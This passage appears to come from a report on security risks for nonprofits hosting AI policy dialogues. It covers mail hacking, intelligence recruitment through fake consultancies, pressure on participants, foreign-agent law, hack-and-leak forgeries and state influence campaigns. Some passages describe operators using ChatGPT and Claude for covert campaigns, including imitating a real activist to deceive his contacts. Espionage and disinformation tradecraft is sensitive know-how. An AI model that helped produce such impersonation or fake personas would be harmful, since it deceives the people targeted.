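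Small hosting companies offer less of this advantage. Lumen found that most victims of the router campaign were associated with outside IT firms, hosting companies and smaller cloud providers in Europe, although it could not tell where their users were. A nonprofit that moves its mail to a small hosting company no longer maintains the server itself, but it still depends on a fairly small team to maintain it.

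### What a nonprofit can control

A nonprofit can reduce what it has to defend by closing an old mail server that it keeps only for its archive and removing software that nobody uses. It should install security updates quickly on whatever it keeps, even though the SolarWinds backdoor arrived in an update. Attackers exploit known flaws in old software far more often than they corrupt a supplier's updates, and CISA continued to recommend prompt updates for Orion itself.

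Securing a home router takes little work. The Justice Department advises owners to replace models that the manufacturer no longer supports, install the latest firmware, check that the DNS servers in the settings are genuine, and block access from the internet to the router's management page. An employer can pay for a new router more easily than it can inspect an old one. Staff should also know to stop if a familiar mail site shows a certificate warning, and to try another network, such as a phone's mobile connection.

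A nonprofit cannot prevent a break-in at Microsoft, a mailing service or a hotel Wi-Fi company, but it can give each supplier a contact address that somebody reads, so that it hears about one. It can also check whether its mail plan logs which messages were opened and how long the provider keeps the log. In July 2023 CISA and the FBI advised organisations to turn on such logging, which then required Microsoft's most expensive licences. The US Cyber Safety Review Board thought providers should include basic logs at no extra charge.

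Deleting old mail would have reduced what Dark Halo could read during its years in the think tank's network. It would have helped less against the Zimbra code, which took only the most recent 90 days of mail. For a convener, those 90 days might still cover the invitations, draft statement and notes of a single meeting.

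## Recruiting experts and putting pressure on participants

A nonprofit with well-protected accounts can still lose its secrets if someone passes them on. Some people do this for money, often believing at first that they are writing for an ordinary client. Others do it because a government controls whether they can go home or see their parents. Security software is little help in either case, because the person is authorised to read the documents and attend the meeting.

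### Recruitment by consultancy

The approach usually looks like an offer of freelance work. A consultancy, a recruiter or a little-known think tank contacts an expert on LinkedIn and offers a fee for a short report based on public sources. Once the expert has taken the money, the client asks for non-public information, such as what officials are saying privately, and wants the arrangement kept secret. The early reports are probably worth little as intelligence, but they show the client whether the expert accepts payment without many questions and has useful contacts.

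Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, was recruited this way and then used the same process on others. He pleaded guilty in a US court in July 2020 to acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which Yeo agreed was accurate, his recruitment began in 2015, when he was a doctoral student in public policy and gave a talk in Beijing on South-East Asian politics. People claiming to represent Chinese think tanks then offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence officers. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese army, and he refused but kept working for them.

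The officers told Yeo that they wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt". They first asked about South-East Asia and later about the United States. At a meeting in a hotel room, one officer asked him for private information about the US Department of Commerce, the trade war and artificial intelligence. More than once, all his contacts asked him exactly the same question, and Yeo concluded that a central office in Beijing was distributing the questions.

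In 2018 an officer told Yeo to set up a fake consultancy and advertise jobs. He gave it the name of a prominent American firm and received more than 400 CVs. He said 90% came from US military and government staff with security clearances. He also searched a professional networking site, whose algorithm kept suggesting people like those he had contacted. The officers advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children.

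Yeo recruited an Air Force employee with money troubles, a State Department employee worried about retirement, and an Army officer at the Pentagon. He told them their reports were for clients in Asia. The Army officer wrote about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and Yeo paid at least $2,000 for the report into the officer's wife's bank account. In November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States to ask the officer for classified information, but the authorities stopped Yeo at the airport and later arrested him. He received a 14-month sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

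Yeo also spent about six months of 2019 in Washington, where he attended several think tank events while looking for people to write papers. As a doctoral student in public policy, he would not have seemed out of place there. The statement does not connect any of his recruits to those events.

The case of Alexander Csergo, an Australian businessman in Shanghai, suggests that a recruit can commit a crime by handing over very little. Bolza writes in *Alexander Csergo* that a woman claiming to be from a Chinese think tank approached him on LinkedIn in November 2021, and that he went on to produce fake, plagiarised reports for two people he knew only as Ken and Evelyn. They met him in empty cafés and paid him with envelopes of cash. AFP's *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China* (2026) says that the topics included critical minerals and Australia's nuclear submarine partnership, and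 that Csergo returned to Sydney in 2023 with a "shopping list" of further questions.

Csergo said that much of his material was publicly available. Newsday reports that a jury still convicted him of reckless foreign interference in March 2026, finding that he should have suspected the pair were working for Chinese intelligence. In September a judge sentenced him to three and a half years. The head of Australia's security service said afterwards that the spies had wanted Csergo to target think tanks, among others.

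The client's middleman may come from the expert's own country. Thomas Pauken, an American living in China, admitted working for China's Ministry of State Security and received a two-year sentence in September 2026. The Justice Department's *American Citizen who Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026) describes how a woman he knew as Cathy paid for trips to the United States, where he met potential sources and gave them laptops and phones for contacting her. He earned at least $100,000 from this work. Two other clients told him his reports went to Japan, but he believed these clients worked for the Chinese government.

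### Warnings about recruiters

In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, sent Parliament an alert about two LinkedIn profiles, in the names of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. It believed the profiles belonged to "legitimate headhunters working for Chinese intelligence officials", according to The Nightly's *UK spy agency MI5 warns MPs over Chinese recruitment 'headhunters' using LinkedIn*. An expert who checked might therefore have found a real recruiter. According to PBS, a British minister said think tank consultants and economists had received similar approaches. The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

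No court has tested the claims in the alert. Two months before the alert, British prosecutors dropped their case against Christopher Cash, a former parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher. STV News' *MPs and Lords warned by MI5 over Chinese espionage using recruitment headhunters* reports that both men denied spying for China.

In June 2026, the security services of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued a broader warning. They attributed the recruitment to Chinese military intelligence and described job adverts for foreign policy and defence analysts (Insurance Journal, *LinkedIn China Spying Threat Prompts Warning From US, Allies*, 2026). *LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork Leveraged for Chinese Spying Threat* (Alger, 2026) lists think tank workers among the potential targets. ICIJ reports that the cover companies have convincing websites and claim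 to be based outside China.

Around the same time, the FBI seized 13 websites of fake consultancies and nonprofits, but the approaches continued. On 30 June Bill Hayton, a British specialist on China, asked publicly whether a Singapore-based advisory firm that was contacting Western security analysts was a front. His question led the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, to a wider group of suspicious sites, which it describes in *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026).

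FDD had earlier connected more than 100 suspicious domains through shared infrastructure such as web servers. Shared infrastructure is weak evidence on its own, but there is more evidence about one of the firms, Nimbus Hub. According to FDD (2026), OpenAI linked Nimbus Hub in February 2026 to people working for Chinese intelligence who had used ChatGPT to write a "social-engineering playbook" for producing flattering, personalised messages.

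Recruiters may also pose as fellow researchers. In November 2026 a US grand jury indicted Di Jin, a Chinese citizen. Prosecutors allege that Di Jin collected intelligence on repeated visits between 2022 and September 2026 while claiming to work for a Beijing think tank, according to CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S.* (2026). The allegations have not been proved, but the case is likely to make American hosts more wary of visitors from Chinese institutes, most of whom come for the reasons they give.

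### The case against Sue Mi Terry

In July 2024, US prosecutors charged Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst and White House official, accusing her of working for South Korea for a decade without registering as its agent. They did not charge her with espionage. Terry was then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a prominent US think tank. Her contacts worked for South Korea, an American ally, and she knew who they were.

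The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) alleges that South Korean intelligence officers gave an expert designer goods, expensive dinners and about $37,000 for a think tank programme she ran. In return, she allegedly promoted South Korean positions in articles and interviews, passed on private information and introduced the officers to US officials. According to the indictment, the $37,000 came in cheques from the embassy and went into a gift account she controlled, and her think tank did not know that an intelligence agency was the real source. The indictment also alleges that FBI agents had warned her in 2014 that South Korean intelligence might offer covert funding for conferences.

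In June 2022 Terry was one of five experts at an off-the-record meeting with the US secretary of state. An officer picked her up by car right afterwards and photographed two pages of her handwritten notes. According to an opinion article in The Hill, her lawyer, Lee Wolosky, claimed the notes were questions she had drafted for the secretary. He also said that she had been a harsh critic of the South Korean government and that prosecutors were punishing the ordinary work of an independent scholar.

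Setty (2026) reports in *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case* that a judge refused in February 2026 to dismiss the indictment, rejecting the argument that enforcing the law in this way deters protected speech. On 13 October, two weeks before the trial was due to start, the Justice Department agreed to suspend the case. It will drop the charges after 12 months if Terry meets conditions that include limits on travel and on contact with the South Korean government. The only reason prosecutors gave was that the agreement was in the interests of both sides.

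Terry admitted no wrongdoing but acknowledged some of the facts. According to Gorman's *US to drop South Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026), these include the handbags, 19 restaurant meals, the $37,000 and the sharing of notes with South Korean intelligence. Gorman describes the notes as prepared "for" the 2022 meeting, whereas ABC News' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst* (2026) describes them as notes "from" it, so these accounts leave it unclear whether the notes recorded what the secretary said. No court has decided whether Terry acted as South Korea's agent or, as Wolosky maintains, in the interests of the United States.

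### What foreign-agent laws require

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), the law in Terry's case, before the Second World War to expose Nazi propaganda. The act allows people to speak for a foreign government, but those who do political or publicity work in the United States for a "foreign principal" must register with the Justice Department, disclose their activities and payments, and label the material they distribute. Deliberately failing to register can bring up to five years in prison. Yeo broke a separate law against acting as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general.

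Terry's case is a good argument for such disclosure. She testified to Congress three times as an independent expert, and prosecutors said legislators could not judge her evidence fairly without knowing about her work for South Korea. An AI expert who secretly takes a government's money while advising on export controls would mislead officials in the same way.

The difficulty is the law's breadth. The Knight First Amendment Institute and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which supported Terry's motion to dismiss, points out that a foreign principal can be almost any foreign person or organisation. Someone can become its agent by acting at its "request", which one appeals court placed "somewhere between a command and a plea". Political activity includes trying to influence the American public on almost any question of policy. The two civil liberties groups argue that, on a broad reading,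 an American environmental nonprofit might have to register because a Canadian partner encouraged it to hold a public event on climate change.

A convener of AI dialogues could also have to register as a foreign agent if it agreed to a Chinese university's suggestion to hold a public event on AI accidents. A small office could barely manage the paperwork, and many officials would stop listening to an organisation labelled a foreign agent. The law exempts academic and scientific work but not political activity, and advice on AI policy could easily count as political.

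The brief's examples are hypothetical, and nothing suggests that prosecutors have charged a nonprofit for hosting an ordinary dialogue. In 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, issued a memo narrowing enforcement, and prosecutors then dropped foreign-agent charges against a Texas congressman and his wife (The Texas Tribune, 2025). But a later attorney general could withdraw the memo. The brief also warns of political misuse, citing letters that a House committee chairman sent in 2018 to environmental groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, which works in China.

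### Pressure on those who attend

A government can put pressure on participants through their families, their passports and their wish to go home. Yuanjun Tang, a Chinese dissident in New York, admitted giving information on dozens of fellow activists to Chinese intelligence between 2018 and 2023. His lawyer said Tang had desperately wanted to visit his ailing parents and had met someone who seemed able to arrange it. His mother and brother died before he reached China.

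Tang, who admitted spying for Beijing, let his handler join an online group chat he had started for 140 people. At his sentencing in November 2026, several people said they believed that relatives in China had died suspiciously after the speakers' own activities became known. Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese dissident who admitted spying for Beijing in the US*, reports that the judge considered such claims impossible to prove and gave Tang three years' probation instead of the five years in prison prosecutors wanted.

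Pressure can also come from another private citizen. A Chinese student at a Boston music college received a nine-month sentence in April 2024 for stalking and threatening a fellow student who had put up pro-democracy fliers. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), a notice from the US counterintelligence centre NCSC, says he threatened to cut off her hands and report her to China's security service. A participant in an AI dialogue might reasonably fear being reported in the same way by someone else at the meeting.

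The evidence of pressure on AI researchers is mostly about travel. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and described advice, not a formal ban. Soon afterwards *The Information* reported that some employees of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had to hand in their passports.

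These restrictions seem to have been aimed at people with commercial secrets. Experts from Tsinghua University still signed the IDAIS statement in London in 2026, so China has evidently not stopped all its scientists from attending safety meetings. It is harder to tell which scientists stayed away on official advice, because they would probably give another reason, such as a busy schedule.

Foreign participants also face risks in China. An exit ban can stop them from leaving the country, sometimes without any charge, and they may learn of it only at the airport. In June 2026 China confirmed that it had detained U Min Zin, an American who founded a think tank on Myanmar, on suspicion of espionage (CBS News, *China arrests U.S. researcher on suspicion of "espionage and endangering national security"*, 2026). Little is publicly known about the evidence. His detention may be enough to make an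 American participant refuse to attend a meeting in Beijing, though one case does not show that policy researchers in general are in danger.

The United States also uses entry to the country as leverage. The State Department adopted a policy against foreigners who work on misinformation, content moderation and online safety, and has used it to bar or try to remove leaders of research organisations. In July 2026, a federal court found in *CITR v Rubio* that the policy probably violates the constitutional protection of free speech. The coalition of technology researchers that brought the case said the policy discouraged its members from travelling and disrupted the coalition's meetings. The policy did not name AI safety, but some people who work on the subjects it covers also work on AI safety.

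There appears to be no public case of a government punishing someone for what they said at an AI safety dialogue. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because someone whose parents have had a visit from the police has good reason not to tell a journalist, and may not tell the organiser either. A leaked participant list could make such visits more likely.

### Reporting home and covert collection

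Participants on every side of an unofficial dialogue usually brief officials when they return, which is how its ideas reach governments, so talking to a government is not by itself a reason to suspect a participant. If a Chinese scientist told nobody in Beijing about an American proposal for reporting AI incidents, the meeting would have achieved little. The debriefings that *The Wall Street Journal* described are a normal part of the work for a researcher who came to bring ideas home, but they put pressure on one who would prefer to say nothing.

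Excluding people by nationality would be unjust, because it would punish them for what their government might do. It would also end dialogue between China and the West, and it would not have excluded most of the people in these cases.

| Person | Background | What is established | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickson Yeo | Singaporean | Guilty plea; recruited Americans for China | Justice Department |
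| Thomas Pauken | American | Admitted working for Chinese intelligence | Justice Department |
| Alexander Csergo | Australian | Convicted by a jury; wrote reports for suspected spies | AFP |
| Yuanjun Tang | Chinese dissident living in New York | Guilty plea; informed on other activists | Neumeister |
| Sue Mi Terry | American, born in Seoul | Some facts acknowledged; no conviction | Gorman |
| Di Jin | Chinese | Nothing yet; indicted in November 2026 | CBS News |

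Six people are not a representative sample, and they include only those whom investigators caught. But an intelligence service would probably prefer recruits who attract less suspicion. The Justice Department's *Singaporean National Pleads Guilty to Acting in the United States* quotes a US prosecutor as saying, after Yeo's plea, that China was using "non-Chinese nationals to target Americans". Nationality may be a better guide to who is vulnerable to pressure, but that is a reason to limit what any participant could be forced to reveal, not to exclude the most exposed people.

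Reporting differs from covert collection mainly in what the other participants know and have agreed to. Under the Chatham House Rule, a participant may tell a ministry that someone proposed a joint incident hotline, but not who proposed it. Hidden payment, a false affiliation or a list of questions from an undisclosed client makes the reporting covert, even if all the information is publicly available.

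The Terry indictment describes one event where the guests knew they were meeting South Korean intelligence and one where they did not. In January 2019 a think tank hosted a private meeting with the head of South Korean intelligence. Terry had told the think tank's director by email that the intelligence service had asked for it. One former US official later called the meeting highly abnormal, but he could choose his words knowing who was there. In July 2022, prosecutors say, Terry invited congressional staff to drinks that South Korean intelligence paid for, and her contact introduced himself as a diplomat. The staff could not take the same care because they did not know that an intelligence officer was present. Terry allegedly told the FBI that it was like "bringing the wolf in".

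## Leaks, forgeries and covert campaigns in public debate

An intelligence service that has stolen a nonprofit's mail sometimes gains more by publishing it than by keeping it secret. In a hack-and-leak operation, a state steals private documents and publishes them, sometimes altered, to damage someone. States also run covert campaigns that need no stolen material, for example by posting the same opinion from many fake accounts. Both kinds of operation can harm people who work on AI policy. The suspicion that follows can also harm them, because sincere critics of AI companies may then look like foreign agents.

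### From a stolen mailbox to the news

A hack-and-leak operation usually goes through five steps, although attackers can leave out the third:

1. Theft: the attackers copy a mailbox or a shared drive, most often after phishing its owner.
2. Selection: they look for the few documents that fit the story they want to tell. Most mailboxes contain a joke, a complaint about a colleague or a frank remark about a donor that looks bad on its own.
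3. Alteration: they add, remove or change a few lines, and put the result among documents that they have not touched.
4. Release: they publish the collection under a false persona, such as a group of activist hackers, with an introduction that tells readers what the documents prove.
5. Pick-up: state media report the story, followed by commentators and journalists who have no connection with the attackers.

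Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017), which named the technique of mixing forged documents into leaks of genuine ones, explains that the genuine documents make the forgeries seem legitimate. A reporter who checks three documents and finds them authentic may well trust a forged fourth. The report also explains that leaks attract readers because they seem to show how people talk in private.

### The report that David Satter did not write

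Russia banned David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Kremlin, from the country in 2013. On 7 October 2016 he entered his password on a fake Google page. He had temporarily turned off two-factor authentication, and someone soon signed in to his account from a server in Romania. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, which describes itself as a group of pro-Russian activist hackers, published some of his documents on its blog.

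Most of the documents showed no sign of changes. The exception was Satter's report for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American grantmaker, about a series of investigative articles at Radio Liberty, a US government-funded broadcaster. Satter gave Citizen Lab the original, and the researchers compared it with the altered version.

| Satter's original | The version CyberBerkut published | What the change suggested |
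|---|---|---|
| Named Radio Liberty as the publisher | Left out or reworded these references | A secret campaign across many outlets |
| Listed 14 articles | Listed 24 | A longer and more intense campaign |
| Covered history, economics and politics | Added articles mainly about corruption around President Putin, several by Alexei Navalny | Foreign money behind Navalny, the opposition politician |

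Nearly all the added articles were real, so a reader who looked one up would have found it. The forgers invented only the articles' connection to Satter's project. CyberBerkut also posted the report as images, which removed the metadata that might have shown who edited the file.

RIA Novosti, Russia's state news agency, quoted people who said the report proved that the CIA was planning a "colour revolution", a popular uprising against the government. Other Russian-language outlets claimed that Satter had ordered the articles published by Navalny's anti-corruption foundation. The hackers had stolen from Satter, but the forgery did more harm to Navalny and the Russian journalists on the list. They had never seen the original, so they could not prove that someone had changed it. They needed Satter to publish his private report, which many victims of theft would refuse to do.

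The forged version also mentioned an article that a Russian journalist was supposedly about to publish. Citizen Lab thought this might mean the forgers had access to surveillance of the journalist. But the researchers never found the article, so the forgers may have made it up.

CyberBerkut had done something similar in November 2015 with papers from the Open Society Foundations, a large international grantmaker. A second leak site later published unaltered copies, which exposed the changes. Someone had added a row to a budget to show a grant to Navalny's foundation, but put a sum of money in the column for the approval date. In a strategy paper, they had changed "news site" to "news sites" but left "an" in front of it.

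Citizen Lab calls its evidence that the Russian government sponsored the operation strong but circumstantial. The phishing resembled the work of APT28, the Russian military intelligence group. The same campaign had 218 targets connected to at least 39 countries. Several dozen of them had held a fellowship from the same funder, so the attackers may have worked from its list of fellows. Citizen Lab receives money from the Open Society Foundations, which could raise doubts about its account of that case, but *Foreign Policy* magazine had already identified several of the changes by comparing the two published versions.

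Forgeries do not always succeed. In 2017 hackers published documents from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France, and the campaign said almost at once that some were fake. The French electoral authority then advised the media not to share the material. Journalists had only days before the vote to work out which documents were real, and the warning probably made them more reluctant to report any of them.

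### The Institute for Statecraft

In Britain, hackers published the papers of the Institute for Statecraft, a small think tank whose conduct was open to criticism. The institute, a charity registered in Scotland, ran the Integrity Initiative, a programme against Russian disinformation. According to DFRLab's *#DigitalSherlocks*, a group claiming to be Anonymous, the loose movement of activist hackers, released a set of the institute's documents on 5 November 2018. The release exposed personal information about a senior fellow at DFRLab, which studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council and had no official relationship with the institute.

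The DISARM Framework's *I00051 "Integrity Initiative"*, an entry in a database of influence operations, notes that the papers included lists of journalists the institute had contacted. It quotes the British Foreign Office as saying that "Kremlin news channels" had published and amplified them.

The Foreign Office was also the institute's main funder. The Canary, a British news site critical of the institute, reported that a minister, Alan Duncan, had confirmed grants of £296,500 in 2017/18 and £1,961,000 the following year. The programme's Twitter account had shared articles attacking Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition Labour Party. Emily Thornberry, Labour's foreign affairs spokesperson, accused the institute, a charity, of using state resources to spread such attacks. Duncan answered that the ministry did not fund the account's management, but The Canary pointed out that the institute's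 funding application had included Twitter activity.

Other critics thought the stolen papers mattered more than the tweets. Statewatch's *Undermining Democracy, Not Defending It* quotes an article by the left-wing outlet Novara Media, which called the documents about the programme's working methods and its activities abroad "particularly shocking". On this view, the public had a right to know what the government was paying for, regardless of who had stolen the papers.

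Scotland's charity regulator, OSCR, opened an inquiry into the institute in December 2018. OSCR found that it did not meet the legal test for a charity and that its trustees had failed in their duty of care. The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, reports that the regulator judged the institute's purposes "not entirely charitable". The institute ended its involvement in the Integrity Initiative, two trustees agreed to leave, and OSCR decided it did not need to take formal action.

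In December 2023, five years after the hack, the UK government's announcement *UK exposes attempted Russian cyber interference in politics and democratic processes* attributed it to Star Blizzard, also called Coldriver, and said that FSB officers ran the group. It also said that the group had compromised an account belonging to the institute's founder, Christopher Donnelly, from December 2021, and that documents from the account had leaked too. The announcement gives no technical evidence, so readers have to rely on the judgement of British intelligence.

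The critics and the government were probably both right. Russia's security service had a motive to discredit a group that worked against Russian disinformation, but a regulator without that motive also found real faults in how the group was run. The tweets about Corbyn, which were the most damaging material in British politics, were already public, but the leak gave people a reason to look at them.

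### Richard Dearlove's emails

In April 2022 a website published more than 22,000 emails from the encrypted Protonmail accounts of a group of prominent Brexit supporters. The best known was Richard Dearlove, who led MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, from 1999 to 2004. The site claimed that he and others were "coup plotters" who controlled the prime minister, Boris Johnson. The site had been registered days after Johnson appeared on television walking with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

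Shane Huntley, who directed Google's threat analysis team, told Reuters that "technical indicators" linked the website to Cold River, also spelled Coldriver (Malay Mail, 2022). The German broadcaster DW also attributes the leak to the group. The British government did not mention the leak in its December 2023 announcement.

The site attracted little attention at first. Goodwin, Campbell and Boros write in *Russia hacked ex-MI6 chief's emails* that The Grayzone, an American site they describe as pro-Kremlin, was the first media outlet to cover it, several weeks later. Dearlove has said that the FSB broke into his emails in the first half of 2020. If so, the hackers may have kept some of the material for almost two years until they saw a use for it. A nonprofit that has been hacked therefore cannot assume it is safe just because nothing has been published after six months.

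Goodwin and colleagues, working for *Computer Weekly* and *Byline Times*, checked the emails for signs of manipulation and tried to confirm their contents from other sources. They concluded that talk of a coup was "clearly overblown" and that the emails mostly showed an amateurish lobbying campaign by retired people. But they also found that the group had planned to hire former intelligence officers to spy on pro-European campaigners, though it apparently never did so. Dearlove and an ally had also asked contacts in and around government to arrange surveillance of the editors of the journal *Nature*, on the baseless suspicion that they worked for China.

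Goodwin and colleagues argue that the public should know who is lobbying ministers, and that nobody would have learned the scale of this campaign without the leak. Dearlove called it a "legitimate lobbying exercise" that the hackers had distorted. His ally, the historian Gwythian Prins, declined to discuss particular claims, saying that nobody can rely on the results of an FSB hack. That answer is reasonable after cases like Satter's, but someone whose emails are all genuine could give it too.

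### Fake accounts in the debate about AI

States have also used covert campaigns to intervene in debates about AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned.

It named the first the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. The operators asked ChatGPT, in simplified Chinese, for short comments that sounded like ordinary Americans blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. They also requested comic strips about a grid operator's auctions for generating capacity, based on a story in a real regional newspaper. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the results on X with links to genuine news reports. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centres.

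OpenAI believes that the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Data centres may have been just one of their assigned topics. They also asked ChatGPT for insults directed at Chinese dissidents abroad, which it refused in at least one case, and for help with work reports on how to make Facebook personas look real and avoid detection.

In the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", the operators asked for comments and cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate technology through tariffs and trade restrictions. They specified that the cartoons show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. Some prompts used the vocabulary of China's police, but OpenAI could not establish who the operators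 worked for.

OpenAI also connected this campaign to a group of X accounts whose supposed owners falsely complained that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. ChatGPT does not appear to have written the complaints, so the connection depends on how the accounts behaved. They repeatedly shared posts from the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours.

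Researchers use the six-category Breakout Scale to judge how far such campaigns spread. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories cover content that reaches more platforms and more real people. Anthropic put a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites in Category Two because it used both websites and X accounts but had no real audience. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day and local news outlets carried it.

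OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One. The posts stayed on X, most got little or no visible response, and no genuine account with a large following repeated the claims about stolen data. OpenAI did not categorise the data centre campaign, but found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" there either.

The scale measures how far a message travels, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. It also suits public campaigns better than private ones. A government that quietly persuaded one senator's adviser would score very low, although this could matter more than a thousand posts.

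OpenAI has a strong interest in the subject because it needs data centres, the second campaign attacked it by name, and a report that links opposition to data centres with China helps its side of the argument. Outsiders cannot examine the prompts it based its conclusions on. However, OpenAI reported that the campaigns had failed, and X independently suspended many of the accounts. There is also a precedent from 2022, when, according to the security company Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a pro-Chinese network attacked Lynas, a rare earths company that planned a processing plant in Texas.

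OpenAI can see only the operators who use its products. It notes that China's guidance for such operations emphasises using Chinese models that run on the operators' own computers. The two campaigns it found may therefore be the work of less careful operators, and a better-run campaign could have gone unnoticed.

### Borrowed names and invented organisations

Anthropic describes nine influence operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None was about AI policy, but several used the names and formats of organisations like those that work on it. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, an Iranian state-aligned operation attributed false claims to the American research institutions Brookings, RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. False attribution requires no theft, and the institution may not hear about it if the claims circulate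 in a language its staff do not read.

Another operation, which Anthropic links with high confidence to United Arab Emirates officials, created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss NGO and published human rights reports in its name. The operator also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the Emirates. Anthropic's account of the result is inconsistent. In its summary it lists testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its description of the case it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience.

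In a third operation, people whom Anthropic connects to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to imitate him in political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. The MEK is not a state, but a state could do the same to anyone who writes a lot in public, including a researcher whom dialogue participants know mainly from group chats.

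Most of the material in the nine cases drew little genuine response. The widest reach came through state media, which already had an audience. Anthropic usually sees an operation while its operators are still preparing it, but cannot track the content once they publish it elsewhere, so its figures for reach are incomplete.

### Accusations against critics of AI companies

Evidence of foreign campaigns can also be used against people who sincerely hold similar views. American opinion turned sharply against data centres in 2025 and 2026. In August 2025, polling by the news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split on having a data centre built near them. By May 2026, 71% were against it and 21% in favour (cited in Masley, 2026, *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*). Some investors and politicians concluded that China must be behind the change.

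The most detailed accusation is in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute argues for more American computing infrastructure, so it has its own interest in the debate. The paper offers three kinds of evidence.

The first is hostile coverage of American data centres that Chinese and Russian state media published under their own names. The second concerns Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits. A *New York Times* investigation in 2023 found that groups in his network worked together and followed Chinese government positions closely. They had supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war group that now campaigns against data centres. The third is money from Swiss and British philanthropists to American environmental and advocacy groups. To connect one of these donors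 to Beijing, the institute cites grants meant to cut the carbon emissions of China's foreign infrastructure programme.

The evidence about Singham is the strongest because it concerns money and coordination. But the institute acknowledged in May 2026 that prosecutors had not charged any organisation in the network under FARA, the American law on foreign agents. The philanthropic grants show that foreigners paid for advocacy, which is a fair subject for debate, but not that a government directed it.

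Two of the Bitcoin Policy Institute's examples come closer to AI policy work. One is a toolkit from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large AI companies, which helps local campaigners use state and local policy to stop data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute describes the toolkit as part of a coordinated campaign, but concedes that this "intellectual layer is domestic". It claims only that some local groups that might use the toolkit have foreign donors.

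The other example is a panel on the dangers of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. Two of the four speakers were Chinese: Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who also advises China's State Council. The Bitcoin Policy Institute calls the panel the "culmination of an influence campaign" and lists the two men's articles and interviews in Chinese state media. The articles and interviews show that the men often express views their government likes. But they appeared in public under their own names, and listeners could take their affiliations into account. Organisers of AI safety dialogues routinely invite people like them, so a critic could make the same accusation against an organiser using only a published list of participants.

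Politicians soon made the same accusation. Portuondo's *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (2026) reports that on 4 June Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led a letter claiming "strong evidence" of Chinese influence on the opposition to data centres. The recipients included the director of the FBI, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026). NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties* quotes Jason Smith, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, as saying investigators had "tracked down Chinese money" in nonprofits that organise protests.

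In July the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) published a letter in which six members of Congress asked the Justice Department to investigate, among other things, whether any organisation engaged in "public advocacy related to AI infrastructure or export controls" should register under FARA. That description would cover many AI policy nonprofits, including people who had nothing to do with the fake accounts described in OpenAI's June report. The letter cites that report and the Bitcoin Policy Institute as evidence, but does not mention that OpenAI had found almost no response to the accounts.

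The replies mostly concern the size of the effect. Brumfiel (2026) found in *The theory taking the rich by storm* that wealthy investors were accusing named opponents without being able to link them directly to China. Masley accepts that foreign interference is possible and that groups connected to Singham's network have helped block data centres in one or two places, but he considers the evidence for a meaningful Chinese role weak.

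*All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) examines an analysis by Alethea, a threat intelligence vendor. *The New York Times* reported Alethea's findings in July. Almost all of the company's examples were foreign outlets or accounts repeating American journalists' work, often for readers outside the United States. A few were more troubling, such as fake pages that appeared to be run from Bangladesh. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that "to suggest so would be dishonest".

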